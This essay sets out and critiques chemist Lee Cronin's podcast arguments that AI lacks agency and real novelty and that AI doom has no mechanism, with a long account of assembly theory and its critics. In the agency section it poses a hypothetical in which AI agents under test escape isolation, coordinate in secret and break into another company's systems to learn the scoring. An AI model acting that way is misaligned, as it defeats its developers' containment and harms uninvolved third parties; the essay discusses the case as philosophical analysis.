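# Lee Cronin's arguments about AI doom and AGI in podcast interviews

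## Who Lee Cronin is, what assembly theory says and where he has argued about AI

Lee Cronin is a British chemist who has held the Regius Chair of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow since 2013. He founded Chemify, a company that uses software and robots to make molecules, and helped originate assembly theory, a proposal for measuring how much selection it took to produce an object. His Glasgow laboratory, the Cronin Group, developed the theory with researchers at Arizona State University, chiefly the physicist Sara Walker. Cronin is often a guest on podcasts, and in interviews since 2023 he has argued that AI systems have no agency, that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is hype, and that people who predict an AI catastrophe never name the mechanism.

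Assembly theory came out of chemistry, and the evidence for it is still chemical. Cronin and his co-authors expect it to apply to computer programs, languages and memes as well, among other things. His remarks on AI rely on two ideas central to the theory, selection and the open-ended production of new things.

### How the theory measures an object

Evolutionary biology explains why some variants survive and others disappear, and physics predicts later states from earlier ones. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, the *Nature* paper on which Cronin and Walker were the corresponding authors, that neither field has a good account of how new kinds of thing come to exist. They propose defining an object by the ways it could have been built. They count as an object anything finite that lasts, that an observer can tell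 apart from other things, and that can be broken into smaller pieces.

An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. For example, if the basic parts are single letters, building the string ABRACADABRA one letter at a time takes 10 joins, because it has 11 letters. Reusing ABRA reduces this to 7, which is the string's assembly index. Three joins make ABRA, three more add C, A and D to make ABRACAD, and the seventh attaches ABRA again.

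Assembly theory treats chemical bonds as the basic parts of molecules. Diethyl phthalate, a fairly simple organic compound, has an assembly index of 8. Chemists seldom know how a given molecule formed, so Sharma and colleagues use the shortest possible route as a conservative substitute for its actual history.

A high index proves little by itself. A random string of letters takes many joins too, and a single intricate molecule could arise through a long run of accidents. Repeating those accidents and getting the same molecule again is far less likely. Sharma and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, the copy number, which is how many identical copies of an object a sample contains. They combine the two in one equation:

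A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

A is the "assembly" of the whole collection. For the i-th kind of object, aᵢ is the assembly index and nᵢ is the copy number. N_T is the total number of objects in the collection, copies included, and e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Σ means adding up the result over every distinct kind of object.

In a pool of 100 objects, ten identical objects with an index of 7 contribute 1,097 × 9/100, or about 99, since e^7 is about 1,097. A single such object would contribute nothing, however complex it is, because nᵢ − 1 would be zero. The contribution grows in proportion to the number of extra copies, while each extra join multiplies it by about 2.718. Ten copies of an object with an index of 15 would contribute about 294,000.

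The formula has changed. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cronin's own laboratory, replaces nᵢ − 1 with nᵢ and sums only over objects with more than one copy. This changes the 99 to about 110 and still gives zero for a single copy. The version in *The Physics of Causation* (2026) includes a further constant, Ω, which for molecules has units of energy per mole. All three versions express the same idea, but it is hard to regard A as an established physical quantity while its definition is still changing.

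The claim that A measures selection is also a conjecture, as Sharma and colleagues say. They support it with simulations, including one in which chains of identical units grow by joining together. At each step, the undirected version joins two chains picked at random from the pool, while the directed version joins the newest chain to a random partner. The team ran each version for up to 10,000 steps and repeated it 25 times. The directed runs reached higher indices and produced a smaller share of the intermediate chains that lie on the shortest routes.

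The selection in this model is the rule about the newest chain, which the programmers wrote. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they are "putting selection in by hand". The simulation shows what traces selection would leave for someone who counts joins and copies. It doesn't explain how selection originates, although the paper opens with that problem.

### The evidence from mass spectrometry

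The laboratory work is the more persuasive part of the case, because chemists can estimate a molecule's index without first working out its structure. Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, began with a model of unguided chemistry. They generated 3 million branching trees of possible joins and calculated the probability that a random walk would arrive at one particular molecule. At an index between 15 and 20, the probability was about one in 10^23, or roughly one molecule in a mole, which is far below what any known instrument can detect.

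To measure the index, they used a tandem mass spectrometer, which isolates one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. A molecule with many dissimilar parts should give more peaks than a small or repetitive one. Marshall and colleagues tested this on more than 100 small molecules and peptides whose indices they had already calculated, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the index and the number of peaks.

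They then used that calibration to test mixtures: bacterial and yeast material, dead and inorganic samples, laboratory "soups" imitating the chemistry of the early Earth, and blinded samples. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, including Cronin and Walker, 2025) reports that in the experiments so far, molecules with an index above 15 have turned up only in samples from living things. This result is the basis for the threshold of about 15 that Cronin's group proposes for detecting life on other planets. A high reading is meant to be a safe sign of life, but a low reading does not rule life out, because many molecules made by life fall below the threshold.

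A 2024 study of minerals casts doubt on that safety. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* gives calculated indices for molecule-like clusters that form in water, without life, before certain minerals crystallize. The indices range from 2 for the simplest clusters to 21 for the most complex, which are found in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite.

Kempes and colleagues responded in the preprint of *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity* (2024) that such clusters lack covalent bonds and that nobody can measure their index directly. If so, the threshold survives as a rule about covalent molecules, which is narrower than the original rule. Marshall and colleagues had said that the method could indicate life based on any elements, provided it was made of molecules. The narrower rule may be enough for a space mission, which would carry a mass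 spectrometer and look mainly for organic compounds, but it is much less than a universal law about complex objects.

### The dispute over compression

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, and his collaborators make the more basic objection that the assembly index is an old measure under a new name.

A program such as ZIP shrinks a file by storing a repeated passage once and pointing back to it. Many such programs descend from methods that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in the 1970s, as does LZW, the critics' favourite example. Reusing ABRA to build ABRACADABRA exploits repetition in much the same way. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argue that this resemblance is a formal equivalence. They argue that the assembly index equals the size of an object's smallest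 context-free grammar, the smallest set of rewriting rules that generates the object. They place the method in the Lempel–Ziv family and conclude that it can reveal nothing about selection beyond what Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability in a message, can reveal.

The group also challenged the chemical results, in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) among other papers. They found that LZW and similar methods separated organic from inorganic compounds as well as the assembly index did, or better, on the same mass-spectral data. A follow-up, *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024), reports a correlation of 0.874 between LZW and the index. It attributes the separation solely to the length of the molecules, for which it says Cronin's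 group had not controlled.

Kempes and colleagues answer the mathematical criticism with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so they have the same Shannon entropy, and Huffman coding (another common compression method) shortens them equally. Yet the first takes 4 joins and the second takes 5, because only the first has a repeated block worth reusing. LZW also differs from the index. On a string of one repeated letter, ten joins can reach 1,024 letters by doubling each time, while ten steps of LZW cover only 55.

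They also prove that computing the index for strings is NP-complete. People can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no one knows a quick way to find one in every case. Entropy, Huffman coding and LZW are all quick to compute, so if no fast method for NP-complete problems exists, the index cannot be strictly the same as any of them.

Ozelim and colleagues were not persuaded by the preprint version of these arguments. They reply that one short string is irrelevant to their claim that the index and LZW converge as strings get longer. They call the point about the difficulty of computing the index a "we-are-better-because-we-are-worse" argument.

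Kempes and colleagues note that the two camps mean different things by "equivalent". If it means giving the same value for the same object, the counterexamples prove Cronin right. Two measures can converge in the long run and still disagree on short strings, and a molecule with an index of 15 is far from any limit. But the comparison with grammars is stronger than the comparison with LZW. Kempes and colleagues point out that some forms of optimal compression are also NP-complete, and they have not ruled out that the index is equivalent to one of these. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Walker co-wrote, uses grammar algorithms to put bounds on the index efficiently.

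Kempes and colleagues do not think such a relationship would hurt the theory, because they say the index describes how matter gets built, while compression describes data. They illustrate this with a polymer whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short computer program can print those digits, so the polymer's algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) is low. Before life began there was no computer to run the program, so chemistry would have had to attach the units one by one, in about as many steps as for a random polymer of the same length. The example separates the index from algorithmic complexity, but it is less useful for separating the index from LZW, which would barely compress the digits of e either.

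The remaining question is whether the index is any better at detecting life. Kempes and colleagues reply that correlation with another measure is not the same as measurement, and that size is a poor guide to life because large, repetitive polymers form easily without it. But data from Cronin's own group suggest that the critics have a point about size. When Rutter and colleagues compared the index with the number of bonds across 32,603 molecules, the bond count accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. For 99 million molecules in the PubChem database, the figure was 72 per cent. The index therefore mostly reflects size, but these figures do not show whether size or the rest of the index distinguishes living samples from non-living ones. The natural way to find out would be to compare living and non-living samples matched for molecular size.

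### The interviews

Cronin discussed his critics at some length on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, two months after the *Nature* paper appeared. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Lee Cronin* records it as his third visit. The chapter list in Metacast's *Lee Cronin* has the response to criticism starting at an hour and ten minutes, followed by a chapter on algorithmic complexity, and then, after two and a half hours, about 17 minutes on AGI. He has returned to AI several times since, and his case is to be found in these conversations:

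- Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 404, 9 December 2023 (the date in Shortform's *Lee Cronin* (2023))
- Doom Debates, a show about whether AI will destroy humanity, with its host Liron Shapira, 30 October 2024
- Robinson's Podcast, November 2025
- Robinson's Podcast again, January 2026
- Wes Roth and Dylan Curious, who cover AI news on YouTube, January 2026

The first and last of these are two years apart, and AI systems changed a great deal in that time, so the year of each remark matters.

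Searches found no recording or transcript of a conversation with Cronin on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), Tim Scarfe's AI podcast. The show's episode lists for April 2021 to 5 June 2024 and October 2024 to 19 November 2026 contain no title with his name.

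## Agency and intent: why Cronin calls AI a tool

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman suggested that people would gradually give AI systems control of power grids and weapons, and that nobody could predict what a far more intelligent system would do with them. Cronin answered that computer scientists make a category error when they say an AI system makes decisions. A category error is attributing to something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as weight to a number. In his view, people make the decisions, and the danger comes from people who intend harm.

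In that conversation, Cronin switched freely between "intention", "decision-making" and "agency". The closest thing to a definition is a second-hand report of his January 2026 interview with Wes Roth. According to the technology site Geeky Gadgets, he sees agency as the ability to make decisions in changing and unpredictable surroundings, often because survival depends on it. By this account, AI systems lack agency because they work within rigid frameworks and can't generate goals independently.

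### Causation as memory

This argument draws on Cronin's view of where things come from. He told Fridman that an object's history is in the object, and he was happy to call that history "memory". He meant that if a complex object exists in many copies, some physical process must have made them, and that process must have a physical home, such as a cell or a car factory. He took care to rule out a mystical reading of the word.

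He explained the idea with four sets of objects, each smaller than the last. The "assembly universe" contains every combination of parts, including those that break the laws of physics. The "assembly possible" contains whatever physics allows, as though every component were immediately available. The "assembly contingent" contains only what can be built from components that already exist. The "assembly observed" contains what people find. Cronin regards the step from the possible to the contingent as the key one, because history begins to matter there. For example, a Tesla breaks no physical law, but it can't exist until there is a factory to put its parts together in sequence.

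When Fridman asked what made the factory, Cronin described molecules in a box with a large supply of atoms. All the molecules decay, so a kind lasts only if it helps build copies of itself faster than they fall apart. If one kind needs ten steps to copy itself and another needs five, the second takes over. Selection would then start with chemistry that maintains itself, before any designer or cell existed. The story is a sketch, though, and it begins with a molecule that can already act as a template for itself, which is much of what an account of life's origin has to explain.

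### From evolution to free will

Cronin traces the development of intelligence from chemistry through the origin of life, multicellular bodies, movement and the senses. He told Fridman that an animal that can see something coming can go on to remember the past, examine the present and imagine the future. Geeky Gadgets gives a similar order from the 2026 interview: basic evolutionary processes, sensing, memory, consciousness, imagination and free will. Memory here means ordinary recall, which is much narrower than the "memory" Cronin finds in a molecule.

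Where agency enters this sequence depends on how it is defined. It comes early if it means making decisions in order to survive, and last if it requires free will. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, credits bacteria, slime moulds and insects with robust agency that evolved long before cognition, but bacteria would not qualify if agency required free will. Cronin uses both ideas in his case against AI. He argues that software doesn't have to keep itself alive and lacks the freedom to begin anything.

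The second idea depends on his view of time. He argued that predicting exactly how two golf balls will collide would require knowing their positions to infinitely many decimal places. A finite golf ball can't store an infinitely long number, so its starting position can't determine everything that happens next. In his view, the past is settled but the future is open, and free will operates at the boundary between them. A person is "set free a little" on a narrow path and has some choice about what to build. Imagination matters because something that exists only in a person's head can change what happens later, which Cronin said breaks the laws of physics as we know them.

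That last claim is stronger than he needs. When an engineer imagines a bridge and then builds it, a state of the engineer's brain helped cause the bridge, and no known law forbids that. The golf ball argument also has a gap. Fridman asked how Cronin knew that the ball couldn't store its position, but a ball may not need to store its position to have one.

An open future would not by itself give people free will. Cronin recalled an argument with the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who told him that randomness doesn't make anyone free, since a person who acts at random isn't choosing. Cronin thought Bach was right on one level. He offered "constrained opportunity" as an alternative and admitted that he was making it up as he went along.

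A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is that computers are finite too. If limited precision makes a brain's future less determined, it should do the same for a chip. A defender could reasonably suggest that brains may amplify tiny physical differences, while engineers design digital hardware to suppress them. But engineers can also feed physical noise into a computer, and Cronin largely accepts Bach's point that noise is not choice. He would need to explain what brains add to noise, and so far he has offered only a phrase for it.

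### The argument step by step

Cronin's remarks add up to an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Agency requires intentions, and so does reasoning.
2. An intention belongs to whoever began the chain of causes that led to an act. Later links in the chain only pass it on.
3. Living things can begin such chains, because evolution gave them needs to serve and gave humans imagination and free will.
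4. People program AI models and people prompt them, so the chain behind anything a model does begins with a person.
5. AI models therefore have no intentions of their own and no agency. They are tools.

Fridman challenged the fourth step. He said that chatbots speak only when someone speaks to them, but that a person could prompt a model to have an intention and then leave it running. Cronin replied that someone had still started it, so the intention came from outside. He added that something in this "causal chain of intention" was very important, but didn't say what.

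The reply works only if the start of a chain matters more than anything that happens along it, and human intentions have causes too. Parents, teachers and genes all helped to produce the person typing the prompt. Cronin himself has traced a chain back beyond human choices. When Fridman asked about cellular automata, simple programs that apply fixed rules to a grid of cells and can produce very intricate patterns, Cronin answered that people choose the rules and that selection produced the people. If the same reasoning applies to a chatbot, the intention behind its answer traces back past the user to natural selection, which has no intentions. Cronin's argument needs free will to stop the chain at the user, so it depends mostly on the least developed part of his account.

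His own research raises another problem. He wants to create life in the laboratory, and he is working on Chem Machina, a chemical computer made of programmable gel that he hopes will train models far more cheaply than present hardware. He doesn't expect it to be intelligent, because it has no brain cells. But he told Fridman that AGI will come eventually, and that the open questions are when and on what hardware. Somebody would have to start that system too, as they would an organism made in a Glasgow laboratory. If either could develop intentions, having a maker doesn't rule out agency. The "category error" claim would then be a prediction about current hardware, which evidence could overturn.

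Cronin could repair the argument by asking what the system has to do once the chain has started, instead of who started it. An organism's goals matter to it because it must keep itself going or die, and a language model has nothing comparable at stake. Hossaini distinguishes organisms, which capture energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, from current AI systems, which pursue only goals that someone else has assigned. Jaeger (2023) calls true agency in artificial systems "extremely unlikely". The paper's listed key concepts include embodiment and autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces itself.

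I find this version much more convincing, but it is less reassuring about the future. Hossaini regards biological-style agency in machines as a more plausible threat than superintelligence because simple organisms developed it without much intelligence. The paper recommends engineering standards that would forbid AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings.

Hardly any of this argument needs assembly theory. The claim that agents need intentions is philosophical, the fact that people build and prompt chatbots is common knowledge, and the evolution of senses and memory is ordinary biology. Assembly theory contributes a habit of explaining things by their histories, and Cronin also connects it with his view of time, but neither helps identify who has intentions. The theory's equation uses only joining steps and numbers of copies, and a high score doesn't indicate agency.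 Taxol, which Cronin cites as one of the most complex molecules that biology makes, has no intentions.

If anything, the theory makes the distinction he wants to draw less clear. It counts both a cell and a Tesla factory as physical processes that hold the "memory" for making complex things, although people designed only the factory. Thousands of identical copies of an AI model would be strong evidence of selection in their past, but that evidence wouldn't show whether the model, its programmers or evolution did the selecting.

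Cronin also told Fridman that we have no understanding of how humans make decisions, which he meant as a reason to doubt that machines make them. But if we don't know what decision-making consists of, it is hard to be confident that a given machine doesn't do it.

### The rescue robot and the clock

The subject came up again ten months later in Cronin's debate with Liron Shapira. The episode listing for Doom Debates' *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) has a chapter on agency and intent at 42:18 and one called "RescueBot's Intent vs. a Clock's" at 47:10. The listing doesn't include what Cronin said about the comparison, but his remarks to Fridman commit him to an answer, and the comparison is a good test of it.

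If intention belongs to whoever began the chain, a clock and a rescue robot are in the same position, since each carries out its designer's purpose, whether that is telling the time or finding survivors. Yet they behave very differently when something goes wrong. If a corridor collapses, the clock on the wall keeps ticking or stops, while a competent robot looks for another way round and searches again if the survivor has moved. We can predict the clock from its mechanism alone, but it helps enormously to know the robot's goal when predicting what it will do. An answer that mentions only the designers doesn't explain this difference, so it would be inadequate.

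Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a way to describe the difference without claiming that the robot has a mind like ours. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions
- having or acquiring goals, and directing resources towards them
- estimating how much each action is worth
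- choosing and starting an action on that basis
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning from outcomes that differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch ranks very low on this scale, and an ordinary clock would rank no higher. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, or to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. A working rescue robot would rank well above the vacuum cleaner.

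Cronin has identified a real difference between AI systems and natural agents such as humans. People still set most of the final goals of AI systems. The systems can form sub-goals and carry out plans, while natural agents can also revise their final goals. But this difference concerns one capacity among several, and Cronin's claim that decision-making comes from human beings is harder to defend. The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, but the car has to decide whether to swerve, with no time to consult anyone. Engineers trained the car to handle such moments, but none of them chose that particular swerve.

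### Having a goal and pursuing one

A system can pursue a goal effectively without the goal being its own. Cronin accepts something close to this for chess, where he says people no longer expect to beat the computer. Programmers gave the computer the aim of winning, and it still beats the human player. Chai and Railton describe how AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, reached championship level by playing against itself, and how its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. The final goal they had given it did not change.

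A hypothetical case challenges Cronin's view more strongly. Suppose a developer gives a group of AI agents a cybersecurity test and tries to isolate them from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages and, without being asked, work together to break into another company's computers. Their main motive seems to be learning how the test is scored.

A defender of Cronin could reasonably reply that people built these agents, trained them, gave them a test and switched them on. Systems rewarded for scoring well might be expected to take an interest in the scoring, so even that aim results from their makers' choices. "Motive" may just be a convenient word for a pattern in their behaviour. Cronin also told Fridman that he fully agreed about the need to think about unintended consequences, and a failure to contain powerful software is one such consequence.

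I think this reply succeeds on the narrow question of final goals. The agents in the imagined case could find a target, coordinate and break in even if all their final goals came from humans.

It works less well for the claim that humans make the decisions. Someone who sets a test doesn't thereby decide to attack another company. A defender could say that people intend whatever follows from pressing the start button, but then every accident would be intended, and Cronin's category of unintended consequences would disappear. Otherwise, the defender has to accept that an attack like this one would be organised and directed at a target although no person intended it. Cronin can still refuse to call that agency, but he would then be using "agency" to mean the power to choose one's final ends, and a system without that power could still do serious things that its users never asked for.

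## Novelty and open-endedness: Cronin's doubts about AGI

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Cronin said that everyone had "gone AI mad" because they misunderstand novelty. In his view, people, unlike current AI models, can come up with things that nothing in the past determined. He thinks intelligence consists of such leaps, so he denies that anyone has built an artificial intelligence yet. He calls the existing technology "autonomous informatics", partly to make people grumpy.

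### What counts as new

Cronin defined novelty as "a genuinely new configuration that is not predicted by the past" and that someone discovers in the present. This definition depends on his view that the past is settled and the future is open, which nobody has yet established as physics. If the early universe had fixed everything that followed, an observer with enough information could have predicted every later object, and nothing would be new in his sense. His example is taxol, which yew trees make. He said that evolution arrived at it by accident, that it exists nowhere else in the universe and that the initial conditions didn't determine it. He would like to run an experiment proving that the universe generates novelty, but he hasn't worked out what it would involve.

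Cronin described life as a "novelty miner". Other researchers call this kind of process open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new things that are not fixed in advance. Sharma and colleagues ask in the abstract of their *Nature* paper how "diverse, open-ended forms" can emerge from physics without a designer.

Cronin also suggested that novelty arises when two things with different histories meet, and that the more their histories differ, the more novelty results. He thinks people are good at producing novelty because their surroundings keep surprising them and they have to survive.

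This recipe doesn't obviously exclude language models. Training one combines the writing of millions of people from different centuries and professions, about as varied a set of histories as anyone could collect. Cronin acknowledged that some people expect training across many domains to produce the leaps he is looking for, and said they might be right.

### Who has to be surprised

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness without relying on any theory of time. It calls a process open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Products are novel if they keep getting harder to predict from what the observer has already seen, and learnable if studying more of the series makes them easier to predict. Tim Rocktäschel of University College London and Google DeepMind, a co-author, discussed such systems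 in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Open-Ended AI* (2024). The episode description compares them to evolution because they are meant to keep learning and improving on their own.

This definition and Cronin's can classify the same system differently. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton that starts with a row of black and white cells and works out each new row from the previous one. If it starts from a single black cell, the middle column looks like a record of coin tosses. Someone who doesn't know the rule can watch for a million rows and still only guess at the next cell. The output isn't learnable for that observer, so the process isn't open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition.

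Cronin first called cellular automata pseudo-complexity generators. But within a minute he decided that they do mine novelty from the future, because with some rules nobody can predict the result.

A recent search of artificial worlds suggests that unpredictability alone is a poor guide. Akarsh Kumar, a PhD student at MIT, described the method on Machine Learning Street Talk in October 2026. The method runs each simulation and asks an AI model what happened. Kumar's team mapped all 262,144 rules in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a well-known cellular automaton, and found the most interesting worlds on one small "island" of the map. Which worlds count as interesting depends on the observer, here an AI model.

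Cronin told Fridman that he would be "sold" if an AI system produced something truly novel that he couldn't predict even with a "full audit trail from the past". For a computer program, a full audit trail would include the code, the data and any random numbers it used. If rerunning the program counts as predicting it, every digital system fails this test, because the second run gives the same output, but if it doesn't count, a simple automaton might pass. The test is also hard to apply to people, since nobody has an audit trail for a brain.

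### Mining the past

In December 2023, Cronin held that current models only recombine what people have made, and that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to forecast. He did not hold that computers could never do more, a separate claim that people in this debate often confuse with the other two.

Cronin told Fridman that everything a language model produces comes from its training set. He distinguished novelty from interpolation, which means filling the gaps between known examples. When Fridman wondered whether such models would ever produce something truly novel, Cronin said he could show on the back of a piece of paper why that was impossible. His example was a model trained on a list of all the primes between 0 and 1,000 to pick out prime numbers. He said it might occasionally guess correctly but wouldn't know what a prime was and would never produce anything outside the data.

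He is right that a finite list doesn't determine the rule behind it. Every non-prime from 4 to 1,000 is divisible by at least one of the 11 primes up to 31, so a model could classify the whole range correctly by checking only those divisors, without learning what a prime is. The shortcut would keep working beyond the training data until 1,369, which is 37 × 37 and which the model would wrongly classify as prime.

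But people usually learn what a prime is from a definition someone gives them, and a computer can use that definition too. Fridman objected that a system might generate an algorithm for finding primes. Cronin answered that this could also be dealt with on paper, then turned to the question of what reasoning is. His example describes the limits of one way of training a model, but it is not an impossibility proof.

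Cronin's deeper argument comes from the physicist David Deutsch. He retells a story from Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* in which a farmer feeds a chicken every day, until one day he wrings its neck. The chicken had noticed a reliable pattern but had no explanation of why the farmer was feeding it. Cronin thinks AI models are in the same position. According to a 2025 essay on the blog The Deep Dish, Deutsch defines creativity as the ability to create new explanatory knowledge, and regards it as all or nothing because anyone who can explain something can in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

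The essay is also sceptical about AGI, but it rejects the idea that language models only repeat patterns. It argues that to predict text better, the models had to learn rules that could solve problems absent from their training data.

A model from Cronin's own laboratory went beyond its training data. His team trained it on the electron densities of millions of molecules, or how the electrons are spread out in each. The training molecules had up to nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), but the model also generated molecules with 12, which Cronin thought looked pretty good. The team also used the system to design molecules that would fit a particular host.

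Cronin said these molecules were new to his team but "not really" novel, because the host constrained them. Chemists who design a drug by hand work under the same constraint, and nobody takes that as proof they lack creativity. He conceded that AI systems can generate new entities but said it "remains to be seen" how novel they are. This was more cautious than the position he had taken when discussing the prime numbers about 12 minutes earlier.

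Assembly theory treats every complex object as a combination of existing parts, which makes it awkward to fault AI for recombination. A new mathematical proof can consist entirely of familiar steps, whether a person or an AI finds it. Cronin's group has begun applying the theory to mathematical theorems, building them up from a minimal set of axioms.

### Brains, hardware and superintelligence

Cronin doubts that current hardware can produce AGI. He told Fridman that the brain runs on 20 watts and takes up very little space, while a ChatGPT cluster needs thousands of watts and people to correct the model. He also thinks brains can combine knowledge from every domain at once. For example, when he called his nephew "Billy" instead of "Bill", which the boy prefers, the nephew replied "All right, Leroy". Cronin was impressed that the boy could make that connection without any training. Fridman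 expected future language models to make the same kind of joke.

The comparison of power consumption is about energy efficiency. It doesn't show that a computing cluster can't find a proof, even if the cluster needs a thousand times as much electricity as a brain to do so.

Cronin's other objection is that AI systems run on Turing-complete machines but their thinking isn't Turing-complete, since they can't build universal explanations. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. If explanation is a form of computation, the right program could do it on ordinary chips, though perhaps slowly and at great expense. To rule that out, Cronin would have to show that explanation involves something other than computation, and he didn't try to.

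He was equally sceptical about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He saw no reason to expect people to build anything more intelligent than themselves, although he accepted that machines could be better at particular things, such as chess. He said people had created the concept of superintelligence the same way they created the concept of God. He also compared it to the self-replicating nanobots imagined by the engineer Eric Drexler, which he considers impossible because there aren't the resources to build them and nobody could achieve the necessary precision. He gave specific physical reasons for ruling out nanobots, but named no comparable obstacle to a machine becoming more intelligent than a person.

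His complaint about the term AGI is stronger. "What is AGI? We don't know," he said, and he argued that we have no conception of intelligence either. People do use the term for quite different things, so a forecast that doesn't define it is hard to check. But this objection also applies to Cronin's own forecasts. In the same conversation he said that AGI wasn't coming "anytime soon", that it would come eventually and that it wouldn't run on current hardware.

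Cronin could reasonably have said that the systems of 2023 lacked abilities that any sensible definition of AGI would include, though that claim would have needed rechecking as the systems improved.

Ten months later, Cronin was still arguing that AI has limits in a debate with Liron Shapira on Doom Debates. They spent about 32 minutes on AI creativity, the complexity of the human brain and whether superintelligence is "fact or fiction", with nearly half of that time on the brain. The episode listing includes these topics but not either man's arguments, so this section uses the reasons Cronin gave Fridman.

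### The evidence since 2023

Mathematics is a good test of the claim that models only recombine what people have made, because an open problem has no answer in the training data. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026, even though the conjecture had been the best-known human guess in any training set. Shapira has cited the result in his show notes, including those for *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance* (2026), a live broadcast on 29 May.

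An earlier result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools uses 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them, produced a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

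These results refute Cronin's claim, unless "comes from the training set" covers anything that builds on earlier work. A defender of Cronin could say that the models learned their methods from human mathematics. They no doubt learned a great deal from it, but human mathematicians learn from it too.

Cronin's doubts have more support for work without a clear right answer. The Deep Dish argues in the same 2025 essay that AI does extremely well when the framework is well defined and trainers can reward correct answers, but falls short of human level when the rules are unclear and answers are hard to verify. In writing, its main example, a model gets constant feedback on spelling and grammar, but nobody can define what makes a long passage great prose, so training produces something like an average of good writers. The essay predicts that any leap to something wholly new will need a person involved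 until AGI arrives. This is one blogger's judgement, not an experiment, and it predates the Erdős result.

This sounds a lot like Cronin's description of systems that mine the past. But his argument depends on a difference in kind between people and machines, and a shortage of clear feedback may be enough to explain the weakness. A mathematician or a computer program can check a proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and discard the failures. It is much harder to check whether a research report has identified the most important finding.

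### Solving other people's problems

Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and other people posed the problem of multiplying matrices quickly. A system that solves such problems and then stops isn't open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define it, because they require a system to keep producing things that surprise an observer. Even solving a hundred problems wouldn't be enough if people had to supply each one.

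People also often do creative work on problems that others posed. Andrew Wiles's proof of a theorem that Pierre de Fermat had stated more than 350 years earlier was still original. An answer can be novel even if the process behind it isn't open-ended. Cronin said he wanted to discuss "fundamental new ideas that generate knowledge" with a superintelligence, and the solution to someone else's problem can contain such ideas. Stronger evidence of open-endedness would be a system that chose its own questions for years, using each answer to decide what to ask next. If AI is weakest where the rules are unclear, as The Deep Dish argues, this would be hard for it, because no rule determines which question is worth asking next.

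If AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks, however, it may not require much open-endedness, because many of those tasks are problems that an employer, client or teacher has set. Cronin could be right that current models lack the kind of creativity he values most but wrong about how far away AGI is.

The AI researcher Ken Stanley, who has also appeared on Shapira's show, shares Cronin's interest in open-endedness but draws a more worrying conclusion from it. According to *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*, Stanley expects a future superintelligence to be open-ended and considers this the root of the danger. A machine that met Cronin's demand for novelty would therefore be the kind that worries Stanley most. He thinks that people who picture a superintelligence as an optimiser relentlessly pursuing a fixed goal will choose the wrong safeguards. He also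 expects that it would still have to make progress through incremental research, because foreseeing future technologies is too complex for it to do much better than people.

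## Existential risk: the claim that doom has no mechanism

Cronin thinks the worry that superintelligence could be dangerous is misplaced. Ken Stanley and Liron Shapira both share that worry, though they picture superintelligence differently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Cronin said that "AI doomers" were driving him mad, and that when you ask them for the mechanism, "they just make something up". Doomers expect AI to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity.

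He made the same argument in a January 2026 interview with Wes Roth and Dylan Curious. According to Geeky Gadgets, he dismissed apocalyptic predictions as speculative and lacking evidence, and said that AI systems have no survival instincts. He explained his reasoning more fully to Fridman.

### Asteroids, anti-gravity and P(doom)

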